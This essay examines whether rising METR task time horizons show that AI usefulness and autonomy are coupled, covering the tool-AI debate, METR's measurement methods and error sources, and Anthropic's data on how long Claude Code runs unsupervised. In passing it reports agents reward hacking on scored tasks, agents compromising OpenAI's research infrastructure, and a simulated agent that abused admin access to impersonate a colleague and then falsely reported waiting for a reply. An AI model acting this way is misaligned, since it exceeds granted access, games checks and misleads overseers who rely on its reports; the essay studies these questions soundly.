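# Whether growth in AI task horizons shows that usefulness and autonomy are coupled

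## The claim that useful AI must be autonomous, and the data now cited about it

The entanglement claim is the view that an AI system able to do very useful thinking will also be an agent, pursuing goals in ways that may endanger people. AI safety researchers have argued over it since at least the early 2010s. If the claim is false, developers could avoid much of the danger by building very capable systems that only give advice and leave the decisions to humans. If it is true, that safer option either does not exist or will not last. For most of its history, the dispute relied on thought experiments and analogies with ordinary software. Since March 2025, people have also been able to cite measurements from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR tracks the length of tasks that AI agents can finish on their own, which has been growing exponentially.

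### Models, scaffolds and agents

A language model is a program that takes in text and produces text. Its developers first train it to predict the next word or word fragment in a very large body of writing, then to follow instructions. A model does nothing between requests. Someone types a question, the model produces an answer, and the person decides what to do with it.

A programmer turns a model into an agent by wrapping it in a second, much simpler program called a scaffold. The same model can also be used in a chat window. The scaffold sends the model a task and a description of the tools it can use, such as a command line and a web browser. When the model's output contains a command, the scaffold runs it, adds the result to the text so far, and sends everything back to the model. This repeats until the model outputs a message that the work is finished or the scaffold reaches a limit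 on time or money. Given a bug to fix, an agent might open a dozen files, edit two of them, run the tests, read the error message and edit one file again, all with nobody watching. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines agents as systems that can act in the world with limited human oversight.

Reinforcement learning trains a model by scoring its attempts at a task. The kind that has mattered most for recent agents uses verifiable tasks, meaning tasks whose success a program can check quickly, such as code that must pass tests or a mathematics problem with a known answer. The model attempts a problem many times, the program marks each attempt, and training adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the steps in successful attempts more likely, so nobody has to demonstrate a solution. This works well for code but badly for something like a strategy memo, because no program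 can tell a good memo from a bad one. An early-2026 forum post, *METR Time Horizons*, links the recent speed-up in METR's numbers to growing spending on this kind of training. The agents in the data were therefore trained by a process that rewards completing tasks, which is close to what worried people in the older dispute.

### The argument over tool AI, 2012 to 2019

In May 2012 Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*, which explained why GiveWell did not recommend donating to the institute. The institute worked on "Friendly AI", the problem of giving a superhuman AI goals in reasonable harmony with human ones. One of Karnofsky's objections was that the institute assumed such an AI would have goals. His counterexample was Google Maps, which scores possible routes by factors such as distance and likely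 traffic and displays the best one. A driver who dislikes the route can change a setting to get another. The software does not act to maximise any quantity of its own, so nothing would lead it to trick drivers into following its directions.

In Karnofsky's general account of the distinction, a tool and an agent both start by calculating which action A would maximise some parameter P, given a data set D. The tool then summarises the calculation for a user, including what A is and what it would probably bring about, while the agent executes A. If programmers can separate the calculation from the step that follows, they can write the summary and leave out the execution. Karnofsky thought they could do this with nearly all existing software and expected the same of general AI, though he was not highly confident of the intuition behind that expectation. In tool mode, he wrote, a general AI "could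 be extraordinarily useful but far more safe".

Karnofsky answered some objections in advance. One was that a system that needs more data has to go out and get it, which is already a kind of acting. He replied that a tool takes its data as fixed and can openly recommend what people should collect next. Another was that somebody would build an agent anyway to get ahead of rivals. He replied that this calls for security measures against reckless builders, who would not stop to use a theory of friendly goals. That may be right about the institute's work, but it concedes a good deal on the wider question, because it leaves open the possibility that agents would outcompete tools.

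Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the institute, had written in an earlier essay, *Dreams of Friendliness*, that an AI that only answers questions "needs goals in order to decide how to think", because it has to plan what to learn and choose among all possible answers. Karnofsky found this vague, since modern software does plenty of powerful optimising in tool mode. In his 2012 reply, Yudkowsky mostly made a different argument. He said that a planner needs clever search because it cannot check every possible action. Even for the Rubik's Cube, it took about thirty years of mathematics and programming to find a method that solved every position in at most twenty moves. A planner that beats humans at hard problems would have to do similar original research, write its own code, and explain the results to people who often could not check them. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter,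 a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The system answers that death is certain and close, the patient gives up on life, and the disease is gone at no cost.

These arguments support the worry that removing an AI's ability to act improves safety less than it seems to, because a powerful adviser can do harm through the person who listens to it. They do not show that useful AI must be autonomous. Yudkowsky's one remark directly about autonomy was that most software acts without asking anyone first. Factory robots and trading programs do so because human advice costs too much or adds too little. A reader commenting on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of this part of the essay, made the same point using self-driving cars and autopilots, and predicted that "tools won't remain mere tools for long".

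Gwern Branwen developed that prediction at length in a 2016 essay, *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*. Half of the case is economic and rests on Amdahl's law, which says that speeding up one part of a process helps less and less as the other parts come to take up most of the time. If a job has nine hours of machine work and one hour of human checking, making the machine a hundred times faster cuts the total from ten hours to about 65 minutes, 60 of them human. Almost all further savings must then come from removing the human. In Branwen's example, a person supervises a high-frequency trading program and causes half of its delay, so no improvement to the program can more than double its speed. The human can also come to limit quality. In "advanced chess", where humans play with computer help, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves and used the machine to catch blunders. By around 2007,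 on Branwen's account, games were increasingly decided by the human partners' mistakes, some as trivial as a misclick. Branwen allows that regulation and the fear of rare disasters may slow the replacement of tools, but expects the pressure to replace them never to go away.

The other half of the essay is about intelligence. An agent can choose only to communicate, which makes it a tool, so the best agent must be at least as good as the best tool. This is nearly true by definition, but it allows for a tie, so Branwen adds evidence that choosing actions makes systems better at learning. DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict the moves in human games. It then went from professional to superhuman strength by playing against itself, because it could explore positions that no human game contained. A statistical trial that can stop early or shift its sampling often needs far fewer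 subjects than one with a fixed plan.

The essay defines actions broadly, including a network's choice of which part of an image to process more closely and a training program's choice of which examples to use next. Systems that make such choices seem to outperform systems that cannot. But a language model answering one question in a chat window already makes choices like these internally, and its user still reads the answer and decides what to do. This half of the case may therefore be entirely correct without showing much about whether a system has to run for hours unsupervised to be useful.

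K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, argued the opposite. He described advanced AI as a growing collection of services in which "agency is optional". His model case is translation. A superhuman translator might draw on deep knowledge of history, psychology and engineering, yet its task ends when it has produced the translated text. Drexler also distinguished being trained with rewards from seeking them. In reinforcement learning, rewards shape a system's behaviour during training, and the finished system works without receiving any. Unlike Branwen, he separated tactical from strategic control when he considered competitive pressure. He argued that speed gives people a strong reason to hand over tactical control in markets and on battlefields. For strategic decisions, the stakes are higher, speed matters less and humans can evaluate advice, so the incentive to give up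 control is weak.

Drexler accepted that people will want systems that plan and act, and he counted stable, task-focused agents among AI services. He denied that anyone needs an agent with open-ended goals to get the benefits of advanced AI. His disagreement with Branwen is therefore narrower than their two titles suggest. An agent that fixes a bug overnight and then stops supports Branwen's economic argument and is also one of the services Drexler had in mind.

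Language models don't fit any of these pictures neatly. They got much of their general ability from predicting text, without needing to act in the world, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that intelligence depends on agency. A single model also does the work of many of the specialised services that Drexler had in mind. Karnofsky was right that calculating can be separated from executing, since a model only produces text for somebody to read unless a scaffold turns that text into actions. But a scaffold is a short program that almost any developer can write, so the two are also easy to combine.

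### Three versions of the claim

People who say that useful AI must be autonomous have meant at least three different things, and evidence for one often does not support another.

In the capability version of the claim, useful work requires autonomy. If so, systems confined to short steps under human direction will fail at valuable tasks that autonomous systems can do, even when the human's time costs nothing. Yudkowsky's remark about needing goals to think and Branwen's argument from learning are early forms of this version.

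The market version of the claim is that buyers reward autonomy. Branwen argues from Amdahl's law that money and use will move towards agents that run without supervision wherever human attention is the slow or expensive part of the work, even if a supervised system could do that work equally well.

The danger version of the claim is that autonomy over long tasks brings goals that may conflict with ours. If this is true, then as agents finish longer tasks, they will more often do things like resist being stopped or acquire access and resources that nobody gave them for the job.

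Suppose a system works alone for a week on a proof, trying hundreds of lemmas and abandoning most of them, until it writes an argument that a proof-checking program accepts, and then halts. Suppose too that the work took far too many steps for a mathematician to have approved each one. This would support the capability version, and would give the market version some support if a university paid for the week. It would not support the danger version, because the system has no aim beyond the proof. Drexler gives the general reason why such a system is possible. Aims like self-preservation and gathering resources serve final goals of indefinite scope that concern the indefinite future. For a task with a fixed end and a fixed budget, pursuing them is wasteful and would make the system worse at its job.

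There are other ways for one version to hold without another. A firm might let an agent sort invoices overnight even if a clerk clicking "approve" on each one would get the same result, so there can be demand for autonomy that the task doesn't require. The adviser in the disease example does harm without acting on its own.

The proof example shows only that long autonomous work and open-ended goals are separate ideas. It does not show that training would produce a system so well contained. More computing power would be useful to the system during that week, and Nate Soares argued in 2023 that anything able to finish long, hard tasks must keep steering back towards its target despite obstacles, which he calls wanting in the behaviorist sense.

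### Why a graph of task length comes into it

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines METR's 50% time horizon as the time humans typically take to complete the tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons* puts the growth in this measure at about threefold a year before 2024 and about tenfold a year by early 2026. According to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, researchers, engineers and businesspeople constantly repost the chart of this growth, usually with the message that AI may soon replace a large share of human knowledge workers.

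The chart of AI task horizons shows agents finishing longer and longer tasks with no human stepping in. It measures only what agents can finish, but its readers also treat it as a forecast of economic value, and so they already join usefulness to autonomy. Someone who holds the entanglement claim can then argue that AI is becoming more useful by doing more on its own, so the two were coupled all along and the advocates of tool AI were wrong. This inference is appealing, and it adds what looks like data to an argument that used to rest on Google Maps and the Rubik's Cube. However, it moves from what agents can finish to what people gain from them, and then to what such agents are like inside, and the horizon doesn't measure either of the last two.

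The inference depends on the answers to two questions. The first is whether the value people get from AI rises with the time horizon, or whether much of it comes from short pieces of work under human direction. The second is whether such a rise would support the entanglement claim, and if so, which versions of it.

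## What a task time horizon measures

METR measures an AI agent's time horizon by timing people on a set of tasks, then estimating how long a task must take a person before the agent fails as often as it succeeds. The agent's own speed does not affect its horizon. An agent with a 50% horizon of two hours might finish a task that takes a person two hours in twenty minutes. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR's web page of current estimates, reports that agents work at several times human speed on the tasks they complete, partly because they often write code in one go and look up fewer things.

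### Timing people and running agents

*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025), a revised version of the paper that introduced the measure, uses 170 tasks from three collections. The shortest 66 are single steps that take a person one to thirty seconds, such as picking out which of four files is a shell script. Another 97 come from HCAST, a collection of software tasks that take between a minute and thirty hours. One is to fix the input files of a molecular simulation (nine minutes). Another is to write a script that converts data from one format to another, working out the rules only from examples (56 minutes). The other seven, from RE-Bench, are machine-learning research problems with a fixed length of eight hours. A program scores every task. By the paper's estimate, tasks have to take about an hour before they could be paid projects on their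 own.

To find out how long the tasks take people, METR hired professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average. They generally had the same instructions and tools as the agents, and METR asked them to work as quickly as they could. They made more than 800 timed attempts, totaling over 2,500 hours. When several people succeed at a task, METR takes the geometric mean of their times, so a task that takes one person an hour and another four hours counts as two hours long. For 21 of the tasks, METR had no usable human time, so researchers estimated one.

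Each agent then attempts each task several times without human help, within limits on time and text output. The original study used about eight attempts, and METR now uses six. Every attempt counts as a pass or a fail. Where a task has a sliding score, METR sets the pass mark at roughly the level that people reach. Agents sometimes get the score without doing the work, which researchers call reward hacking, so METR searches the attempts for signs of it and several human reviewers check what it finds.

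### The formula and an example

Agents pass most of the short tasks and fail most of the long ones. METR fits an S-shaped logistic curve to these results, with the logarithm of human time along the bottom. On that scale the step from ten minutes to twenty is as large as the step from five hours to ten. The curve is

p = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

where p is the chance of success and t is the human time for the task. The fitting procedure chooses h and β separately for each agent. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The other number, β, sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Some tasks are close relatives of each other, and the procedure gives each member of a large family less weight so that the family does not dominate. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) also gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

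horizon at p = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

At 80% the bracket equals one quarter, and the 80% horizon is h × (1/4)^(1/β).

For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, which dates from November 2025 (newer models have long since overtaken it), had a 50% horizon of 2 hours 41 minutes and an 80% horizon of 31 minutes. The first is 5.2 times the second, or about 2.4 doublings. The log-odds of success (the natural logarithm of the ratio of successes to failures) are 1.39 at 80% success and zero at 50%, so they fall by about 0.58 per doubling of task length, which corresponds to a β of 0.84. An eight-hour task is nearly 1.6 doublings longer than the 50% horizon, so its predicted log-odds are about −0.92, which is a success rate of a little over 28%. For a one-hour task, the same curve predicts about 70%.

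These predictions are only as accurate as the horizon estimate they use. A table METR published in January 2026 lists the same model's horizon as 173 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval of 81 to 411 minutes. With the same slope, the predicted success rate on an eight-hour task is 18% at the low end of that interval and 47% at the high end.

The formula also becomes unreliable at very high success rates. It gives GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 99% horizon of about 41 seconds, a figure too unreliable to use. Thomas Kwa, first author of the original paper, explained why in *Clarifying limitations of time horizon*, a January 2026 post on METR's blog. To measure a 99% horizon, METR would need around 300 very different tasks in each band of lengths, with far fewer than 1% of them broken or unfair, but it has only 228 tasks across all lengths.

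An agent at its 50% horizon tends to succeed consistently at some tasks of that length and fail consistently at others, rather than having an even chance at each. In METR's example, GPT-5 had a 50% horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. Of the tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) found the same pattern across 26 models. If repeated attempts at a task were independent, about 60% of the sets of attempts would be all passes or all failures, but 83% were. Someone who learned which tasks an agent can do could therefore safely hand over longer ones than its 80% horizon suggests, but without that knowledge they would have to check them all.

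### From two seconds to 27 hours

OpenAI's language model GPT-2, released in 2019, had a 50% horizon of two seconds, and its o3 model, released in April 2025, had a 50% horizon of 110 minutes. Between those releases, Kwa and colleagues found that the horizon of the best models doubled every 207 days, with a 95% interval from 166 to 240 days. Horizons at 80% success were four to six times shorter but doubled at almost the same rate.

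"Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks" also examines a sample of failed attempts. A GPT-4 model from late 2023 had 31 failures in the sample, and in 12 of them it kept repeating an action that hadn't worked. OpenAI's later o1 model did this in only 2 of 32 failures. It most often failed by giving up too early, though the tasks it failed were harder. Some of the growth therefore came from agents getting better at noticing mistakes and trying something else.

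In January 2026 METR moved to a larger set of tasks, Time Horizon 1.1. It has 228 tasks, up from 170, and 31 of them take people eight hours or more, up from 14. The estimated doubling time since 2019 is 196 days with either set, but the estimate since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the estimate since 2024 fell from 109 to 89. The new tasks lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4, by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%, which makes the recent trend steeper. METR had not found any large error, and thinks the new tasks probably differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones. The change in tasks alone shortened the estimated doubling times since 2023 and 2024 by about a fifth.

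By then the best models failed few of the existing tasks. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in early 2026. In May METR added a warning to its page that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with those tasks. Adding longer tasks is expensive because people have to be timed doing them. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI*, a forum post, estimates that timing two people on each of fifty new 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of specialist work and could easily cost over a million dollars.

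METR built harder tasks. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in November that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months and that public models reached up to 27 hours on the new tasks with checkable answers. That doubling time is longer than the 89 days METR had calculated for the period since 2024, but the two figures come from different tasks and models, so the comparison is not evidence of a slowdown.

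In the original paper, Kwa and colleagues extrapolated to a horizon of one working month, or 167 hours, and expected AI to reach it between mid-2028 and mid-2031. At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon of 27 hours would grow to 167 hours in nine or ten months, reaching it in the autumn of 2027. They had allowed for a date this early if the faster growth of 2024 and 2025 continued. They also said that most of their uncertainty came from a possible future change in the trend and from the difference between their tasks and real ones, neither of which their calculation included.

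### How wrong the numbers could be

In his January 2026 post, Kwa complained that people overstate how precise the measurements are. METR had put Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with a 95% interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. He wrote that he had no idea whether the true figure was 3.5 hours or 6.5. The larger set of tasks brought the top of that interval down from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times, which is still wide. Most of the width comes from the choice of tasks, because two tasks that both take a person three hours can differ greatly in difficulty for an AI. Since an easy set raises every model's measured horizon, comparisons between models are somewhat more reliable than the horizon of any one of them.

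The shape of the fitted curve can also distort the horizon estimate. METR's Alexander Barry altered the data so that Opus 4.6 passed every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered results were strictly better than the real ones. This happened because a logistic curve predicts almost certain success on very easy tasks. When an agent fails a few of them, the fitted curve becomes shallower, so it crosses 50% at a longer task length and 80% at a shorter one. The usual method therefore tends to make the 50% horizon too long and the 80% horizon too short.

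Barry tried about a dozen other ways of fitting the data. One treats failure like death in a medical survival study. Toby Ord's half-life model is the simplest version, with a constant risk of failure for each minute of human time. For recent models, the reasonable alternatives cut the 50% horizon by up to 35% and raised the 80% horizon by up to 100%. Leaving out the publicly available tasks lowered Opus 4.6's horizon from 12 hours to just over 7. Training on the public tasks could produce such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on them. Barry attributes the drop to the model being unusually good at optimisation problems, which include several of the public tasks.

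The human times are noisy too. Barry estimates that 80% of individual timings are within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of researchers' estimates are within a factor of four. The tasks that appear longest are probably shorter than they seem, because extreme values in noisy data tend to be exaggerated. Correcting for this could reduce Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, though Barry stresses that the correction is very uncertain.

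There is also an error in the other direction, because METR calculates task lengths from successful attempts only. Someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task may take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that including failed attempts raises horizons by 28% to 47%. Kwa leaves them out on the grounds that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. It is hard to say which error is larger.

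The growth rate is much more robust than the horizons themselves. In every variation that ErnestScribbler tried, the doubling time changed by less than 10%, even though one plausible systematic error shifted the horizons by a factor of 2.3. This is expected because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. If every horizon METR has published were ten times too long, and horizons doubled every 3.6 months, AI would reach any given horizon only about a year later than the graph shows.

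Errors that grow with task length are more worrying, because they would change the slope of the trend. METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and estimated the times for the rest. Tom Cunningham, a colleague of Kwa's, has pointed out that a consistent bias in those estimates would distort how much progress seemed to accelerate in 2025. ErnestScribbler suggests that stronger people may have been given the harder tasks, which would cause a similar problem, and has asked METR for the data to test this. The finding that horizons have grown exponentially since 2019 is therefore much more secure than any estimate of how much that growth has sped up.

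Nguyen and Fithian asked whether a doubling of the time horizon means the same thing everywhere on the scale. METR's method assumes that difficulty for an AI rises in a straight line with the logarithm of human time. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape and found a nearly straight line except between about 2 and 30 minutes, where it is nearly flat. Tasks that take a person 25 minutes are hardly more difficult for an AI than tasks that take three. A model can therefore go from a horizon of 3 minutes to one of 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases and look the same on the graph. Their version predicts results on tasks left out of the fitting better than the best of METR's own variants does. The two methods differ most for models with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes, most of them from the GPT-4 era, and hardly at all for the strongest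 models.

Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the exponential growth. They also calculated an ability score for each model without converting it into human time, and after rescaling, these scores matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So the graph tracks something real about the models, even where the labels in minutes are off. But they warn that the straight line may not continue for tasks longer than the present maximum of about 30 hours, and the next stretch could be unusually flat or steep.

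Lewis (2026), in *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y-axis*, argues more generally that scores on any benchmark can rank models but cannot show how many times better one is than another. Human time was supposed to solve this problem by providing a natural unit. Nguyen and Fithian's evidence indicates that it works for most of the range but breaks down in one part. Even where it works, a horizon ten times as long means tasks ten times as long, and nobody has shown that this makes a model ten times as capable or useful.

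### Whether the tasks resemble real work

People use the graph to forecast AI capabilities as well as to compare models on software problems. According to Transformer, the AI Futures Project, which wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, called it "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs". The most serious criticism of this use is that the tasks are unrealistic, and much of the evidence for that comes from METR itself.

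The tasks are self-contained and well specified, with a clear test of success. METR says they are much "cleaner" than most paid work. In the original study, Kwa and colleagues rated the longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes while the agent is working. Among tasks of the same length, agents did worse on the messier ones. METR also reports that performance improved at a similar rate on the messier and cleaner tasks, with no sign of a plateau. That is a good reason to doubt that progress stops when work gets messy, but it doesn't show how far behind agents are on messy work, and even the messiest of these tasks were scored automatically. In a later study, METR judged agents' work as a whole instead of relying on automatic tests, and performance dropped substantially.

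The people METR times are also new to each task. This makes the comparison with agents fair, since the agents are new to it too, but most employees know the project they work on. Kwa and colleagues tested how much this matters on a small set of changes to METR's own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the people who maintained the code, and the agents' results fitted the contractors' times. If that ratio applied generally, work that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who knew the project between 1.5 and 5.5 hours. The sample is too small for much confidence in the ratio, but METR itself recommends thinking of a new hire or a freelancer when reading its numbers.

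OpenAI's SWE-Lancer benchmark is more directly relevant to whether longer horizons mean greater usefulness. It consists of about 1,400 freelance software jobs with real payments totaling more than a million dollars. OpenAI observed no correlation between what a job paid and how often models succeeded at it, although better-paid jobs would be expected to take longer and so be harder for a model. Kwa, who reports this result, writes that he still doesn't know why. This is one benchmark, and pay may be a poor guide to working time. Even so, success, task length and economic value are not related here in the way that readers of the graph tend to assume.

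Time horizons may also overstate real performance because developers train their models heavily on the kind of automatically scored tasks METR uses. Kwa concludes that METR could make automatically scored tasks that don't overestimate it at all only by building more realistic training environments than the AI companies do, which is hard. *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, by the research organisation Epoch AI, finds that progress sped up on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics, and warns that progress on work that is harder to check may not have sped up in the same way.

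### Other kinds of work

METR has applied its method outside software. Horizons in mathematics were fairly similar to those in software, but horizons in visual computer use, where an agent looks at a screen and clicks, were 40 to 100 times shorter, partly because models had trouble seeing what was on the screen. Kwa gives Claude Sonnet 4.5 a horizon of about two minutes for making coffee in the real world. METR found exponential growth in other domains too, from very different starting points, and expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude.

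A horizon may not mean much for some kinds of work, because the method only makes sense if tasks that take people longer are also harder for AI. METR found a low correlation between human time and AI difficulty for questions about videos. Nguyen and Fithian cite an April 2026 study by Matthias Mertens and colleagues that found human time to be a weak predictor of AI success across a broad range of economically relevant tasks. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, reports far shorter horizons for real work inside OpenAI and Google than extrapolations of the METR graph would suggest.

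By late 2026 METR was testing work that calls for judgment. Its September assessment of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 (METR, 2026) used a task called Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, and a test of conceptual reasoning called Language Model Conceptual Argumentation. The November update included more such work. In one task, models designed new AI evaluations, and the METR researchers who scored them considered none useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another task, models rated philosophical arguments and did worse than people. But Kinniment and colleagues found that models were improving on tasks that are hard to score, so these weaknesses are not fixed.

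The gap probably exists because reinforcement learning is hard to apply to tasks such as choosing a new research direction, where success takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America gives the same explanation. METR now words its assessments accordingly. In November it judged Claude Mythos 5.2 to be a substantial step above an earlier Claude "on verifiable tasks", and METR (2026) thought it unlikely, though with some uncertainty, that the model could fully automate AI research and development.

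An agent doing METR's tasks also gets its instructions once and then works until it stops, with no further input from a person. Most projects that take people months involve colleagues and a manager, so Kwa says there is no right answer to what a three-year horizon would mean. It might mean that an AI could replace somebody who gets ordinary feedback from a manager, or that it could do the whole job alone. METR also never runs the same model on the same task with somebody guiding it step by step. Its results therefore show that unassisted agents are getting better, but not how much better a model might do with a person directing it, or whether that advantage is growing or shrinking.

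### Reading a horizon of 27 hours

Kwa defines the horizon as the amount of serial human labour that an AI can replace at a 50% success rate. "Serial" means that each part of the work depends on what came before. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems still count as one-hour tasks, because a thousand people could do them at once. A long task in METR's sense is more like debugging a complex system, where every fix exposes another problem that only makes sense to someone who remembers what they already tried.

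A 50% horizon of 27 hours therefore means that an agent, with no help after the instructions, solves roughly half of the problems that would take a skilled person new to the project about 27 hours of connected work. These are self-contained technical problems, probably in software or machine learning, whose solutions a program can check. The true horizon could easily be half or twice as long. Anyone who needs an 80% success rate has to choose much shorter problems, and Kwa notes that some work is only worth automating at 98% or more.

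## How long agents work without human input in practice

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures on how long people leave agents to work alone, which is separate from what the agents could finish unaided. At first sight, these figures look very different from METR's graph. In early 2026, a typical stretch of work by Anthropic's coding agent lasted less than a minute. Some of the gap is real, but much of it comes from using the word "autonomy" for things that can vary separately.

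### Four meanings of autonomy

People use the word for at least four things:

- what a model can finish alone, which METR's time horizon measures
- how long an agent runs between one human input and the next
- what an agent may do without asking, such as which commands it can run and which accounts it can use
- whether a system sets its own aims or works on aims that somebody gave it

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to move a program to a new database, a job that would take a person five hours. The agent issues 200 commands over forty minutes with nobody watching, and the program works. The developer then repeats the job with the agent set to ask before every command, and approves all 200 without reading them. The agent issues the same commands and produces the same program.

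The agent has the same aims in both runs and is equally able to do the job alone, because a keypress gives it no help. But the time between human inputs falls from forty minutes to about twelve seconds, and the agent, which acted freely in the first run, needs consent for everything in the second. An observer could reasonably call the second run either closely supervised or autonomous.

If the developer reads each command before approving it, the result may still be identical, but the developer could have stopped a bad step. If the developer types even one correction, such as the name of the right server, the run no longer shows what the model can do alone, because the model has received information it lacked. A simple count of human inputs does not distinguish these cases.

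What agents are permitted to do can also change suddenly. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that on 20 July the company found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. OpenAI temporarily shut down the container service it used for training, then restored it with much tighter restrictions, although the models' capabilities had not changed.

An agent's access can let it do things it isn't permitted to do. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent was logged into the company chat as an administrator, so it could rename accounts, though nothing in its task authorised that. It renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for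 a reply. The run achieved nothing, but it lasted 22 minutes, which by running time alone would make it more autonomous than nearly everything in Anthropic's data.

In a footnote, Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) says that autonomy emerges from a deployment rather than being a fixed property of a model, and that it depends on the model's behaviour, how the user oversees it and the design of the product. This describes running time and permission well. It fits unassisted ability less well, since METR measures that by keeping the deployment the same for every model. The distinction matters for the entanglement claim because figures on running time and permission bear mainly on its market version and provide very little evidence about aims.

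### What Anthropic found in Claude Code

Anthropic's study, published in February 2026, draws on millions of interactions with Claude Code, the company's coding agent, and with the programming interface that other businesses use to access its models. For Claude Code, Anthropic could follow whole sessions, and it timed each turn from when the agent started working until it finished, asked a question or was interrupted by the user.

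The median turn lasted about 45 seconds and stayed between 40 and 55 seconds over several months. Nearly every percentile below the 99th was also fairly stable. But the 99.9th percentile, which only one turn in a thousand exceeds, rose from under 25 minutes in late September 2025 to over 45 minutes in early January 2026, then fell to about 42. Anthropic suggests that the fall was partly because the number of users doubled between January and mid-February, and partly because people returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work.

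The steady median is weaker evidence than it looks, because it could stay the same even if every user gave the agent longer jobs over time, as long as large numbers of beginners kept arriving with short ones. Anthropic makes roughly this point and has also published figures that separate users by experience.

By default, Claude Code asks the user to approve each action. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. Experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. Anthropic interprets this as a change in how users oversee the agent. Beginners rarely need to interrupt because they approve every step, while experienced users let the agent run and step in when something goes wrong.

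That reading is plausible, and it fits the case of the developer with the approval key, where more human inputs need not mean more supervision. But the approval figures cover only people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so a user had to start about five sessions a day to reach 750 by mid-February. Such unusually heavy users may have trusted agents more from the start, so experience probably explains only part of the difference. Anthropic adds that experienced users may interrupt more because they attempt harder tasks.

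Many turns end because the agent stops to consult the user. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it stopped to ask more often than people interrupted it. It most often stopped to offer a choice between approaches (35% of such stops), and in 12% it asked for a password or other access. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction 32% of the time, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much another 17% of the time. A turn can therefore be short because of a design decision, a missing password or a mistake, and its length alone isn't enough to tell which.

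Anthropic's staff intervened an average of 5.4 times per session in August 2025 and 3.3 times in December, while the success rate on the hardest category of tasks doubled. This is better evidence than turn length because it includes whether tasks succeeded, although Claude judged which sessions were hard and which succeeded.

In the data from other businesses, independence and difficulty are only loosely connected. Claude rated the autonomy of nearly a million individual actions from 1 to 10, where a high score meant that the agent seemed to be operating independently. Automatically sending meeting reminders averaged 7.6, while moving reactive chemicals around a laboratory averaged only 2.9. A person can send a meeting reminder in a minute or two, so agents can run with almost no human involvement on tasks that would fall near the bottom of METR's scale.

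Agents seem to get somewhat less supervision on harder tasks. Anthropic found apparent human involvement in 73% of actions overall, 87% on the simplest tasks and 67% on the most complex. The share may fall because approving every step becomes impractical when there are hundreds. Claude classified the actions, and manual checks showed that it tended to report human involvement where there was none, so the true shares are probably lower.

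### The deployment overhang

Anthropic concludes that models can handle more autonomy than they exercise in practice, which it calls a "deployment overhang." One reason it gives is that the longest turns lengthened smoothly across model releases. If how long agents ran depended only on ability, each new model should have produced a jump. A gradual rise looks more like people slowly learning to trust the tool and giving it more ambitious work.

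The study also cites METR's estimate that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of nearly five hours, compared with 42 minutes for the 99.9th percentile turn in Claude Code. Anthropic warns that the two figures are not directly comparable, because its own measures how long the agent ran and METR's measures how long the tasks take people, so the sevenfold difference should not be read as an overhang. If an agent works six times as fast as a person, 42 minutes covers about four hours of human work. On that assumption, the longest turns in Claude Code were already close to METR's horizon for the model.

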